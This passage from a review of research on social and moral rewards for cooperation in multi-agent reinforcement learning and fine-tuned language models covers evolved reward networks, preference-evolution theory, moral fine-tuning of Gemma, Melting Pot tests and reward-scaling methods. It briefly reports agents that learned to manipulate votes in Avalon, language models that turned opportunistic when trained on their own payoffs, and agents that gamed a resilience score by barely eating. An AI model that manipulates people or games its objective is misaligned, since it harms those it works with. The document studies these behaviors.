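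The formula can produce such a motive. If s is the players' combined recent reward, consider

intrinsic reward = max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 10)

These numbers are only for illustration. The reward rises with s until s reaches 10 and then falls, so an agent gets more reward when the group eats, but less if the group eats too fast. In Cleanup, where the apples grow back as long as the river is clean, the second term would only be a hindrance.

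This reading is plausible, but it rests on the general pattern of the weights. Wang and colleagues did not, for instance, test whether networks evolved in one game failed in the other. The difference still fits the finding that guilt worked in Cleanup and envy in Harvest, and it supports their argument that a designer may not be able to guess the right motive for a new game.

The researchers nevertheless made several choices that shaped the outcome. They gave the reward network the other players' rewards as input, which made it easy for the search to find a use for them, and every agent knew those rewards exactly. In the second scheme, the program defined cooperative behavior and identified without error who had cooperated. In the third, the researchers selected networks on the group's total return, which moved the social preference from the agent's reward formula to the selection rule.

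A different selection rule could have produced different motives. The group's total return does not depend on how the players divide it, and equality tended to be lower in Cleanup than in Harvest, even in groups that earned a lot. A designer who wanted an even split would have had to include equality in the fitness score.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared reward network could represent a cultural norm, which spreads because groups that follow it do well. They also compare it to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pick up from one another. In the experiment, a program gives every agent in a group the same network and adds up the group's returns. Real norms and plasmids have no such program, so the experiment shows that selection between groups can produce cooperation, but not how such selection would arise.

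### When agents can see each other's motives

Economists have studied the same problem with equations. Güth and Yaari (1992) proposed that theorists stop treating preferences as fixed and ask which ones would evolve. In this approach, people act on their preferences, which may include fairness or spite, but their material payoffs determine how fast each preference spreads. Güth and Yaari found that a preference for reciprocity could survive in a game whose players knew each other's preferences.

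Alger and Weibull's (2018) survey of this field, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, uses a Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 2, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4) to illustrate why that knowledge matters. Nearly everyone is selfish and defects. A few newcomers value mutual cooperation at 7 instead of 2 and value all other outcomes at their material payoffs. A newcomer prefers to defect against a defector, since 1 is better than 0, but to cooperate with a cooperator, since 7 is better than 4. Two newcomers are therefore in a Stag Hunt and can cooperate with each other.

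Suppose everyone can see who is a newcomer, and newcomers make up a tenth of the population. Selfish agents meet only defection and earn 1. A newcomer earns 1 against the selfish and 2 against its own type, so its average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. Its type spreads, and the advantage grows as it does. (The survey gives the newcomers' average as 2 − ε, where ε is their share of the population. That swaps the shares of the two types. It should be 1 + ε, which is still more than 1.)

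Now suppose the types look alike, so a newcomer has to treat everyone the same way. If half the population are newcomers, each expects a value of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 from cooperating and 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 from defecting, so it cooperates. But its material payoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1, while a selfish agent earns 2.5, so the newcomers' share shrinks. Once it falls below a quarter, even newcomers prefer to defect, and after that nobody cooperates.

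Visible motives help only if they are hard to fake. An agent that looked like a newcomer but always defected would earn 4 from each newcomer it met and would soon outnumber them.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved more general results for two-player games with a finite number of moves. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable population must play efficiently, meaning that no other strategy would give players more if everyone used it. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not efficient. If preferences are hidden, the players in a stable population must behave as selfish players would in equilibrium, even if their preferences are not selfish.

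Visible motives can favor aggression as well as cooperation. In the Hawk–Dove game, two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 4 while the dove gets nothing. Selfish players who meet each other play hawk two thirds of the time and earn 2/3 on average. An agent that visibly prefers to play hawk whatever happens earns 4 against a selfish opponent, because the opponent does best by playing dove.

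Aggressive agents spread until they meet each other so often that they earn no more than the other type. Banerjee and Weibull showed in 1995 that the two types can coexist, and with these payoffs they do so when 10 in 13 agents are aggressive. Selection keeps the aggressive motive even though both types then earn about 0.15, less than a quarter of what everyone earned before the aggressive type appeared.

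In other games, the motive that selection favors depends on how one player's effort affects the other's. Bester and Güth (1998) studied players who choose efforts x and y, with payoff (b − x)x + cxy for the first player. If c is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more worthwhile. The stable preference then puts weight 1 − c/2 on a player's own payoff and c/2 on the other player's. At c = 0.5, for example, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

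The altruist works harder than a selfish player would, and its partner, seeing this, works harder too. The altruist gains from its reputation for kindness even if it never meets another altruist. If c is negative, each player's effort harms the other, and the stable weight on the other player's payoff is also negative. A visibly spiteful player works harder than a selfish one would, and its opponent responds by doing less, which benefits the spiteful player. (In the survey's text, the spiteful player does less and its opponent does more, but the payoff formula implies the reverse.) Alger and Weibull suggest that communities that hunted big game, where hunters depended on each other's efforts, may have evolved more altruism than communities that gathered scarce food.

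### When motives are hidden but like meets like

If motives are hidden and matching is random, the theory predicts that selfishness is stable in a large population. Conditions were similar for Wang and colleagues' individual networks, which did not lead agents to clean. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Alger and Weibull asked what happens if motives stay hidden but similar agents meet more often than they would by chance, as relatives and neighbors do.

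They measure this tendency by an index σ. For a rare type in a two-player game, σ is the chance that its partner is of the same type. It is 0 under random matching and 1 among clones. For siblings who inherit a trait through a dominant gene, it is 1/2. The stable motive turns out to be

value of a move = (1 − κ) × payoff against the partner's actual move + κ × payoff if the partner made the same move

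with κ equal to σ. Anastassacos and colleagues' introspection reward, in which an agent also receives the payoff from meeting a copy of itself, has the same form.

The Prisoner's Dilemma above shows why κ should match σ. Let σ = 0.8, and suppose agents must cooperate or defect without randomizing. In a population of cooperators, a rare defector meets a cooperator 20% of the time and another defector 80% of the time, so it earns 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, while cooperators earn 2. An agent with κ = 0.8 weighs the payoffs in the same way, valuing defection at 1.6 and cooperation at 2. It therefore cooperates, which leaves a rare newcomer nothing to gain by behaving differently. Alger and Weibull stress that such agents need no desire to help their group.

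The cleaning example works the same way. If σ is the chance that each of a rare cleaner's four partners is also a cleaner, it can expect 4σ cleaning partners. Each one gains it 8 apples, while its own cleaning leaves it 12 apples worse off. The motive therefore spreads if 32σ is more than 12, which means σ must be above 0.375. Matching cooperators together raises σ toward 1. When agents share a reward network, σ is exactly 1 because every partner has the same network.

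The theory therefore accounts for the order of Wang and colleagues' results, but it fits their experiment only loosely. It assumes an enormous population whose members already play an equilibrium given their preferences, whereas their 50 agents were still learning. The agents' motives were also not completely hidden, since every reward network received the others' recent rewards as input and any agent could fine another. This may be why individual networks helped somewhat in Harvest under random matching, though agents with those networks also fined each other more than agents with a shared backward-looking network did.

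### Motives that agents adjust themselves

In the economic models, material payoffs decide which motives survive. Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2026), in *The pursuit of happiness*, let agents change their concern for others whenever that makes them happier. An agent's happiness is

uᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)πᵢ + Σⱼ pᵢⱼuⱼ + hᵢ

where πᵢ is its material payoff, pᵢⱼ is how much it cares about neighbor j's happiness, and hᵢ stands for its circumstances, such as health or security. Caring has a price, because qᵢ grows with the size of the agent's concern for others.

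Suppose each 0.1 of concern takes away a tenth of the happiness an agent gets from its payoff. If an agent has a payoff of 3 and its neighbor's happiness is 5, adding 0.1 of concern for the neighbor gains it 0.5 and loses it 0.3, so it starts to care. If the neighbor's happiness is only 2, the agent would gain 0.2 and lose 0.3, so it remains indifferent. This example ignores any effect of concern on what the two agents do. In general, agents in this model come to care about those who are happier than they are, and rich agents tend to be selfish. Spite can appear only if an agent's circumstances are bad enough to make hᵢ negative, and it is directed at the worst off.

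These results are mathematical and involve no learning agents, but they suggest that designers should be careful about letting agents adjust their own social rewards. An agent that does so to increase the reward it experiences will give weight to the rewards of neighbors who are already doing well. That does little to help an agent that cleans the river and goes without food.

### Rewards learned from ranked episodes

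Evolution needs many generations of agents. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, learned a social reward from a fixed set of recorded episodes instead. Their game, which resembles Harvest, has two agents and a tree of 16 apples on an 8 by 8 grid.

The researchers first recorded 500 episodes in which the agents moved at random and the program removed some apples halfway through. They then scored each episode on how well the group withstood the loss, compared with an undisturbed episode. The score combined how much each agent ate, how many apples were left, how equally the agents shared them and how long they went between meals. It used the harmonic mean, which is low if any of these is low.

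The next step was to find a reward function R that agreed with the ranking. If episode A scored higher than episode B, then the sum of R over all the steps of A should exceed the sum for B by some margin. None of these random episodes had to show good behavior, since R only had to match their ranking. Finally, new agents trained on R plus their own reward for eating.

These agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 test episodes with new kinds of disruption, far less often than agents trained on apples alone. They also ate more in total and kept the tree alive longer. They scored significantly higher on resilience than the selfish learners, but not significantly higher than QMIX, a standard method for training teams.

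A larger version had four agents, three trees and 50 test episodes. Agents with the learned reward ate the last apple in 6 episodes, compared with 25 for selfish learners and all 50 for agents that moved at random. Agents with the learned reward ate an average of 22.9 apples, and selfish learners ate 16.7. Resilience was 0.89 for agents with the learned reward and 0.81 for selfish learners, but the difference was not statistically significant.

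The method still depended heavily on its designers. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried 27 versions, and the best one used six quantities they had picked by hand instead of the raw grid. These included the number of apples left, each agent's distance from the nearest apple and the density of apples around each agent. The computer only had to find the weights. The researchers think 500 episodes were too few for a neural network to learn useful quantities on its own.

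They also rejected some versions with high resilience scores because the agents protected the apples by hardly eating any. The score was meant to measure what was good for the group, but the researchers still had to judge the resulting behavior themselves before choosing a reward. They did not compare the reward they chose with inequity aversion or any other hand-written social reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning the reward works better than writing it by hand.

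## Language models trained with social rewards

Unlike the agents described so far, whose networks had learned nothing before training, a language model has already learned to predict text written by people, much of it about sharing, bargaining and betrayal. To train it with a social reward, researchers present the game as a written prompt that lists the payoffs and reports what happened last time. The model chooses an action by writing its label, which consists of one or more tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A program reads the reply, calculates the reward and adjusts the existing network, a process called fine-tuning. The program usually also penalizes the model for departing too far from its original behavior, so that it can still write sensible text.

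### Moral rewards for simple learners

The main work on training language models with social rewards began with much simpler agents. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) turned three moral theories into rewards. Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone, deontological ethics by whether it follows a rule, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses. In these experiments, the moral reward replaced the agent's own payoff.

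| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Own payoff plus partner's payoff |
| Rule-based (deontological) | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs) / (sum of the payoffs) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

A fifth type of agent combined equality and kindness, and behaved like the kindness agent. Each agent kept a table of the return it expected from each move, given what both players had done in the previous round. Pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times.

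In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the moral agents except the equality agent learned to cooperate with each other every time, and a selfish learner exploited them every time. The equality agent avoided exploitation by defecting against the selfish learner. But it ended in mutual defection with a copy of itself in half the runs, since both players get equal payoffs whether they both defect or both cooperate. It exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to too little training.

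The rule-based agent always cooperates with a selfish learner, even when the learner defects, which is odd because its rule allows retaliation. Once a partner has defected, neither move earns the agent any reward, and it can avoid later penalties whichever it chooses, so its table should give both moves the same value. The constant cooperation may come from the way the program breaks ties.

### Fine-tuning a language model on a Prisoner's Dilemma

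Companies commonly fine-tune language models on human ratings of their answers. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) objects that this leaves the values being taught implicit in the ratings, whereas a reward formula makes them explicit. But somebody has to write the formula for a particular environment.

The experiments used Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. The prompt contained the payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4), both players' last moves, and a question about which action the model would take to get the highest score. It used "action1" for cooperation and "action2" for defection and left out the game's name, to keep the model from repeating text about the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training data.

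The researchers tested four main rewards. Any reply other than the two labels earned −6. The last column gives the results against tit-for-tat, a program that copies its opponent's previous move.

| Reward | What the model received in each round | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own payoff | To defect almost always |
| Rule-based | −3 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, otherwise 0 | To keep the rule almost always, and to cooperate in general |
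| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | To cooperate |
| Game and rule | Its own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the rule | To cooperate about half the time while avoiding breaking the rule |

The utilitarian reward is the summed payoff described earlier, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Under the combined reward, defecting gains 1 point but loses 3 if the partner has just cooperated, and has no penalty otherwise. Two agents that always defect never break the rule, because neither has cooperated, so the rule alone cannot get them out of mutual defection. The rule is easier to apply in practice, because the agent only has to remember its partner's last move, while the utilitarian reward requires it to know its partner's payoff.

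Training lasted 1,000 episodes of five moves each, or about 5,000 moves. The reputation agents in Cleanup each trained for 100 million steps, but the matrix game is far simpler than Cleanup, so pretraining explains only part of the difference. Tennant and colleagues trained each design with five random seeds. They left out occasional runs in which the model never gave a legal answer. This happened in about one in six of the early attempts.

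Tennant and colleagues describe constant defection, the selfish result, as an equilibrium against tit-for-tat, but over five rounds that begin with tit-for-tat cooperating, it earns 8 points while constant cooperation earns 15. The training program may have credited each move only with the payoff from its own round, in which case defecting always earns 1 point more within that round. If so, the selfish baseline learned only from immediate payoffs, and the experiment did not test whether a model can learn that cooperation earns more in the long run.

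Tit-for-tat also limited what the rule-based model could learn. Tit-for-tat defects only after its opponent has defected, so a model that cooperates rarely has a chance to learn how to respond to defection. In later tests against an opponent that moved at random, the rule-based model mostly defected after a defection, although it had generally learned to cooperate during training.

When two models trained against each other, the results were similar, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

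### Unlearning a selfish strategy

Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. These models became more cooperative, but by the end of training they cooperated less than models given the moral reward throughout. The paper states that the two groups played similarly in later tests, but also reports that models trained on anything other than a purely moral reward fell further short of the moral standards.

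The researchers use "unlearning" to mean that the model prioritizes its principles differently. They do not claim that training erased the selfish strategy, and the experiment measured only the models' choices.

### Transfer to other games

A model that has learned a moral principle should still apply it when the payoffs change. Tennant and colleagues tested their models on the training game and four others, against an opponent that moved at random. They used new labels for the moves, "action3" for cooperation and "action4" for defection. They measured moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward available and the one the model received.

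The new games included Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Bach or Stravinsky, players earn points only if they choose the same action, but they prefer different actions. In Defective Coordination, players get 4 points each if both "defect," 1 each if both "cooperate," and nothing if their choices differ.

The rule-based model almost never defected against a cooperator in any of these games. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. The payoff matrices show how much this reveals. Against a random opponent, an agent that always makes the same move can expect these total payoffs per round for the two players:

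| Game | Always "cooperate" | Always "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

Always cooperating does as well as trying to maximize the total payoff in every game except Defective Coordination, where the utilitarian model did worst. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model learned a bias toward cooperation because cooperation was always best in training. The test of the rule has a similar weakness, because an agent that always cooperates can never break it. The utilitarian model kept the rule about as well as the model trained on it.

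### A principle or a label

Further tests suggest that the models had partly learned which label to write. When the researchers restored the original labels but swapped their meanings, the models kept choosing the same labels. The selfish model still chose "action2," which now meant cooperation, so it appeared very moral, while the morally trained models appeared worse.

The layout of the payoff table also mattered. Most models behaved much as before when the researchers reversed only the rows or only the columns. When they reversed both, the selfish models looked more cooperative than the moral ones, because they picked the action that was now in defection's old position.

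The models' choices hardly changed when the prompt gave the same payoffs in sentences instead of a table. They became closer to random when the prompt gave no points and described two friends who share a flat, each of whom can clean it or wait for the other to do so. Even then, the selfish model leaned toward waiting and the moral ones toward cleaning. A prompt that named the Prisoner's Dilemma without listing its payoffs had a similar effect.

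Even this leaning is hard to interpret, because cleaning was "action3," and the lower-numbered label had also meant cooperation in training. In another test, the prompt mentioned a game and the two labels but didn't give payoffs or explain what the labels meant. Most models still chose one of the labels more than 80% of the time, and the rule-based model strongly favored "action3." Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model may have either extended its learned values to games in general or learned to pick the lower number. A test that made "action4" the cooperative choice in the shared flat would help distinguish between these explanations.

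*MoralReason* (2025) objects more broadly that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model generalizes. It also criticizes the method for rewarding only the final answer and not the reasoning behind it. Tennant and colleagues had instructed the model not to explain its answer.

### What the model brought from pretraining

Testing the model before fine-tuning is the obvious way to separate the effect of the reward from that of pretraining, but this comparison failed because the original model seldom gave a legal answer to the standard prompt. It still could not produce legal answers when Tennant and colleagues told it to act as a utilitarian or a deontological person. These prompts also kept the request for the highest possible score, which conflicts with the moral instruction. Because the model could not reliably follow the answer format, it is unclear what it would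 have chosen.

The comparison between fine-tuned models is the best evidence that the reward mattered. The models started from the same weights and saw the same prompt, but the game reward produced defection while the moral rewards produced cooperation. The researchers also repeated the selfish training with the labels' meanings swapped. The model cooperated slightly more at first but again ended up defecting almost every time, so the reward overcame any initial preference for one label.

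Pretraining may still have made some lessons easier to learn. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted Fehr and Schmidt's inequality formula to a Gemma model's choices in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The guilt weight was about 0.54 and exceeded the envy weight, the reverse of the usual human pattern. As shown earlier, a guilt weight above 0.25 makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. If Gemma's weight carried over to this game, which it may not, the model would have leaned toward returning cooperation before any moral training.

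Other models also enforce fairness without any added reward. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a model was shown how one player divided $30 with another, and could give up part of its own $10 to eliminate the divider's earnings. Several models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, punished unfair splits. In Harvest, by contrast, an envious agent needed a designed penalty and long training before it started fining others.

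These tendencies differ between models. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that Qwen3 and Phi4 relied on repeated encounters and competition between groups to keep cooperating. Cogito cooperated more overall, possibly because it understood the game less well. A fine-tuning study therefore needs a baseline from the same model and a check that the model understands the payoffs.

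### Asking instead of training

Many studies of "prosocial" language models prompt the model to be fair, or give it information that might encourage cooperation, without changing its weights. The agents in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), for example, follow prompts to write down their own and each other's reputations and to pass on gossip, which can help them choose partners. They get no reward for a good reputation, unlike the agents trained with a reputation reward in Cleanup.

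A request can have little effect on a model when it conflicts with another goal. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act morally, especially when doing so reduced their own payoff. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to divide resources among other people, so the models had nothing to lose by being fair. Even then, models given a persona that cared about a particular kind of fairness did not consistently achieve it.

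These results do not show that fine-tuning would have worked better. Comparing the two methods would require a model that can follow the prompt before training, which Gemma2-2b-it could not do reliably.

### Other ways to train social behavior

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on example choices rather than on the payoffs of its own moves. It used one formula for a selfish player and another for *homo moralis*, a type that also considers what would happen if its partner made the same move. A program calculated the best choices under each formula in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves after the other, and GPT-4o learned to copy those choices.

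Other researchers do use rewards, but to train social skill. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) trained models in open-ended conversations such as negotiations. A good remark can come in a conversation that fails, so the method addresses this credit assignment problem by scoring each remark separately. It also scores remarks on several qualities instead of one. Both features improved the results. But rewarding a model for handling people well doesn't necessarily make it care about their welfare.

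The difference is clearest in Avalon, a game in which players with hidden roles argue and vote, and some benefit from deceiving the rest. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) fine-tuned models on whole games of this kind and tested them against models without that training. The fine-tuned models became particularly good at inferring hidden roles from the discussion and predicting what others would do. In separate tests, models also learned to sway votes and win approval for teams when the reward explicitly measured those effects. Unlike Jaques and colleagues' influence reward, these rewards specified how the designer wanted other players' behavior to change, but they still did not require the influenced player to benefit.

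*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models that started with cooperative tendencies became opportunistic when ordinary reinforcement learning trained them on their own payoffs in two-player social dilemmas. The paper keeps the rewards but replaces the learning algorithm with an adaptation of Advantage Alignment, which takes into account that the other player is also learning.

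*CoopEval* (2026) instead changes the game, testing six language models in four social dilemmas with added mechanisms meant to make cooperation worthwhile. It argues that simply encouraging models to be prosocial may fail once they face real incentives and become more capable.

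## Whether the cooperation lasts

A group that cooperates at the end of training can later stop cooperating. Selfish newcomers may join and benefit from the others' work without contributing. The agents may meet partners with unfamiliar habits. The game may change, for example because apples become worth more. Or the designer may stop giving the social reward while the agents go on learning. Cooperation can survive one of these changes and collapse under another, so each needs its own test. Most of the designs described so far were scored with the same partners and payoffs as in training.

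### Strangers in a familiar game

The Melting Pot suite tests how agents perform with newcomers and unfamiliar partners. A research team can train its agents on one of the suite's games without a time limit. The test then freezes the agents' policies and places them in the same game with bots that were absent from training. The score is the average return of the trained agents alone. They are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. In another scenario, every player is a copy of one trained agent.

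The designers trained the bots by rewarding them for particular events, such as cleaning the river, and sometimes used a script to combine several skills. One bot in Clean Up cleans only while another player is cleaning.

Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on 21 games for a billion steps per agent. Each algorithm had a selfish version and, except in purely competitive games, a version in which every agent trained on the group's average return. The table gives average returns for V-MPO, which had the best overall score.

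| Game and partners | Selfish | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, seven trained agents | 0 | 189 |
| Clean Up, four trained agents and three free riders | 0 | 28 |
| Clean Up, six trained agents and one bot that cleans if another agent does | 66 | 251 |
| Harvest, 16 trained agents | 16 | 66 |
| Harvest, 14 trained agents and two greedy bots | 16 | 25 |
| Harvest, ten trained agents and six greedy bots | 16 | 13 |
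| Prisoner's Dilemma, eight trained agents | 7 | 19 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, six trained agents and two defectors | 7 | 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one trained agent and seven cooperators | 21 | 6 |

### Selfish newcomers

In Harvest, two greedy bots removed most of the benefit of sharing reward, and six made the shared-reward agents worse off than selfish ones. The selfish agents earned about 16 points whichever co-players they had. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors eliminated that benefit. All three algorithms did worse with shared reward than without it, both against six bots in Harvest and against two defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

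The bots in Harvest also tended to knock other agents out with a beam, and the best defense was to hit the bots whenever they approached a patch. Agents with a shared reward may have had little practice at this, because knocking out a restrained partner in training lowers everyone's reward.

The results in Clean Up are less clear. Three free riders cut the average return from 189 to 28, but selfish learners earned nothing with the same companions. Even an agent trained in that scenario on its own reward earned nothing. Exploitation may not explain the whole drop, because the test draws its players at random from the trained group and may leave out the usual cleaners. If two of the seven had specialized in cleaning, four random draws would include neither 26% of the time. Seven copies of a single agent averaged only 14 points, which also suggests that the group had depended on a division of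 labor.

Guilty agents can be exploited in the same way, and selection on individual return did not favor cleaning when matching was random. Envy is different because an envious agent's fines reduce the payoff of selfish agents too.

### Partners with unfamiliar habits

Agents trained with shared rewards can score lower with unfamiliar partners even when those partners cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a shared-reward agent earned 6 points when it joined seven unfamiliar cooperators, compared with 19 among its training partners. In Stag Hunt, shared-reward agents using another algorithm, OPRE, averaged 42 points together but 16 when they joined bots trained to hunt stag.

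Leibo and colleagues suggest that shared-reward agents learn only to cooperate and are then exploited by defectors, but this cannot explain their low scores among partners who cooperate. In these games, agents earn points through encounters that one of them has to start. An agent that receives a share of everyone's points has less reason to start encounters itself, so the lazy agent problem may partly explain the low scores.

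In Clean Up, by contrast, shared-reward agents did better than selfish ones with several kinds of unfamiliar agents, including bots that took turns cleaning. Across the suite, bots also usually earned more alongside shared-reward agents, except in games that needed close teamwork, which the shared-reward agents had not learned to play.

These results come from a single training run per algorithm and game. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) used three runs and expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Shared-reward agents again did worse overall, but they were the only ones to beat random play significantly in Clean Up. They also did best in open-field Harvest and in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, where they had been weak in the earlier edition. The researchers had changed both the scenarios and the algorithms, so results for a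 particular game seem to depend a good deal on these choices. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that to do well throughout the suite, an agent would have to adjust its balance of self-interest and generosity to the situation.

A 2023 contest based on the suite had 23 teams and 51 held-out scenarios. The average score was about 1.2 on a scale where 1 was the best earlier baseline. But the winning entry used hand-written rules for each game, so its success provides little evidence about learned cooperation.

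Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyzed the entries' abilities in *Beyond the high score*. Their model covers seven social demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness, and predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability to meet the demand if the scenario makes it, and otherwise the entry's base rate, which is the same for every absent demand. High-scoring entries had high base rates, but some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues infer that leading teams may have gained their advantage in scenarios where cooperation was unnecessary.

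The model makes this pattern likely. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, raising the base rate from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the predicted score from 0.48 to 0.70. Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, so the base rate strongly affects the total. High base rates are therefore weak evidence that teams targeted uncooperative scenarios, though they show that a high contest score is poor evidence of cooperation.

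*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on games from the suite, including Clean Up and Stag Hunt. A later contest applied the same idea to language models. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), some entries did well in particular scenarios, but few coped with a wide range of settings and partners.

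### When rewards change size

Changing the reward for an apple can greatly affect agents that are still learning, but not a frozen policy, which no longer learns from reward. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, list worn sensors, shifting demand and inconsistent human feedback as possible causes of such changes. They studied changes that rescale or shift everyone's rewards equally, which leaves the underlying dilemma the same.

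Such changes can stop a social reward of fixed size from supporting cooperation. In MATE, the token system that Mizuno and colleagues extended, agents reward each other with tokens worth x points. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the tokens support cooperation only if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With the payoffs used in the experiment (R = −1, P = −2, S = −3, T = 0), a token must be worth at least 1 point. If every payoff becomes five times as large, the minimum rises to 5 points.

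Altmann and colleagues replace the token with a difference between rewards. Their method, DRIVE, works as follows:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbors.
2. Each neighbor subtracts that figure from its own average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the difference to its training reward, and the neighbor subtracts it. With several neighbors, each agent uses the lowest difference.

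Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a partner that cooperates. The defector reports 0, and its partner, which has averaged −3, replies with −3. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −3 and its partner with 0. An agent now does better by cooperating, whether its partner cooperates (−1 instead of −3) or defects (0 instead of −2). Multiplying all the payoffs by five doesn't change which action is better.

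The researchers trained each method 20 times on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, on Coins with two and four agents, and on Harvest with 12. In different tests, rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to 2% of it, rose in steps, or swung between near zero and a declining maximum. DRIVE kept cooperation high throughout, except for brief dips when the swinging rewards came close to zero.

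MATE matched DRIVE in Coins and Harvest while rewards were constant. When rewards changed, cooperation under MATE declined in every case except Harvest with steadily growing rewards. The size of the token cannot be the only reason, because cooperation also fell when rewards shrank, and a 1-point token is more than large enough in that case. With Yang and colleagues' gift networks, cooperation persisted in four-agent Coins but declined in the other games.

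The experiment is a poor test of inequity aversion, which failed to produce cooperation in this game even before the payoffs changed. The method's penalties are proportional to differences in reward, so they should scale with the rewards. The problem was the weights, α = 5 and β = 0.05, which had worked in the apple games. Under the payoff matrix that Altmann and colleagues give for this method, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15, still better than the −1 for cooperating. The guilt weight, β, would have to exceed 1/3 to make defecting worse.

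The formulas suggest that some of the other motives would need retuning if the size of the game's rewards changed. A share in others' rewards would scale with those rewards, but an influence reward measured in nats would not, and neither would the penalties for missing a target angle, cleaning less than average, or breaking a moral rule (3 points). If apples became worth 10 points each instead of 1, these fixed rewards and penalties would carry a tenth of their former weight relative to the apples.

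Cooperation may be less likely to survive changes to the game's structure than changes of units. Envy helped five agents manage Harvest but led to heavy losses when Mohamed and colleagues trained seven agents on another map with a different algorithm.

### Taking the social reward away

Removing an agent's social reward doesn't change its policy if the agent has finished learning. But if it keeps learning from the game's reward alone, it may stop cooperating.

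In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4), cooperation became the better choice once each agent received half of the other's payoff. If that share is removed, an agent that defects by chance earns one point more than it would have by cooperating, so training makes defection more likely. Both agents should eventually earn 1 point per round instead of 3.

Cooperation may decline slowly at first. For a simple learner that cooperates with probability p, the average push toward defection is proportional to p(1 − p). This push is about 25 times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, because an agent that rarely defects has few chances to learn that defecting earns more reward. Cooperation could therefore look stable after a short period of extra training even if it is not.

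Reciprocity can make cooperation worthwhile without any social reward, as in the earlier example of a partner that never forgives a betrayal. With the present payoffs and a chance δ of another round, cooperating with such a partner is at least as good as betraying it when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 1/3. The social reward might then be needed only until the agents have learned to reciprocate. Baker's agents, which still cooperated in tests with selfish rewards, fit this idea, although those tests did not show what further selfish training would do.

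Even reciprocity may not last. While all agents cooperate, one that would retaliate against defection earns the same reward as one that would not, so training does nothing to preserve the tendency to retaliate. If agents lose this tendency, defection becomes profitable again.

Altmann and colleagues similarly argue that if all DRIVE agents stop exchanging reports, they become ordinary selfish learners and may return to mutual defection. They base this on reasoning, not an experiment. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, language models that started out cooperative became opportunistic when trained on their own payoffs. This is some indirect evidence for the argument, but the models' cooperative tendencies did not come from an engineered social reward.

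Tennant and colleagues trained language models on selfish rewards first and moral rewards afterward. Reversing the order would directly test whether cooperation lasts once the social reward is removed. Researchers would train agents on a social reward until they cooperated, then set that reward's weight to zero and continue training long enough for rare defections to have an effect.

### Shaping a partner's behavior

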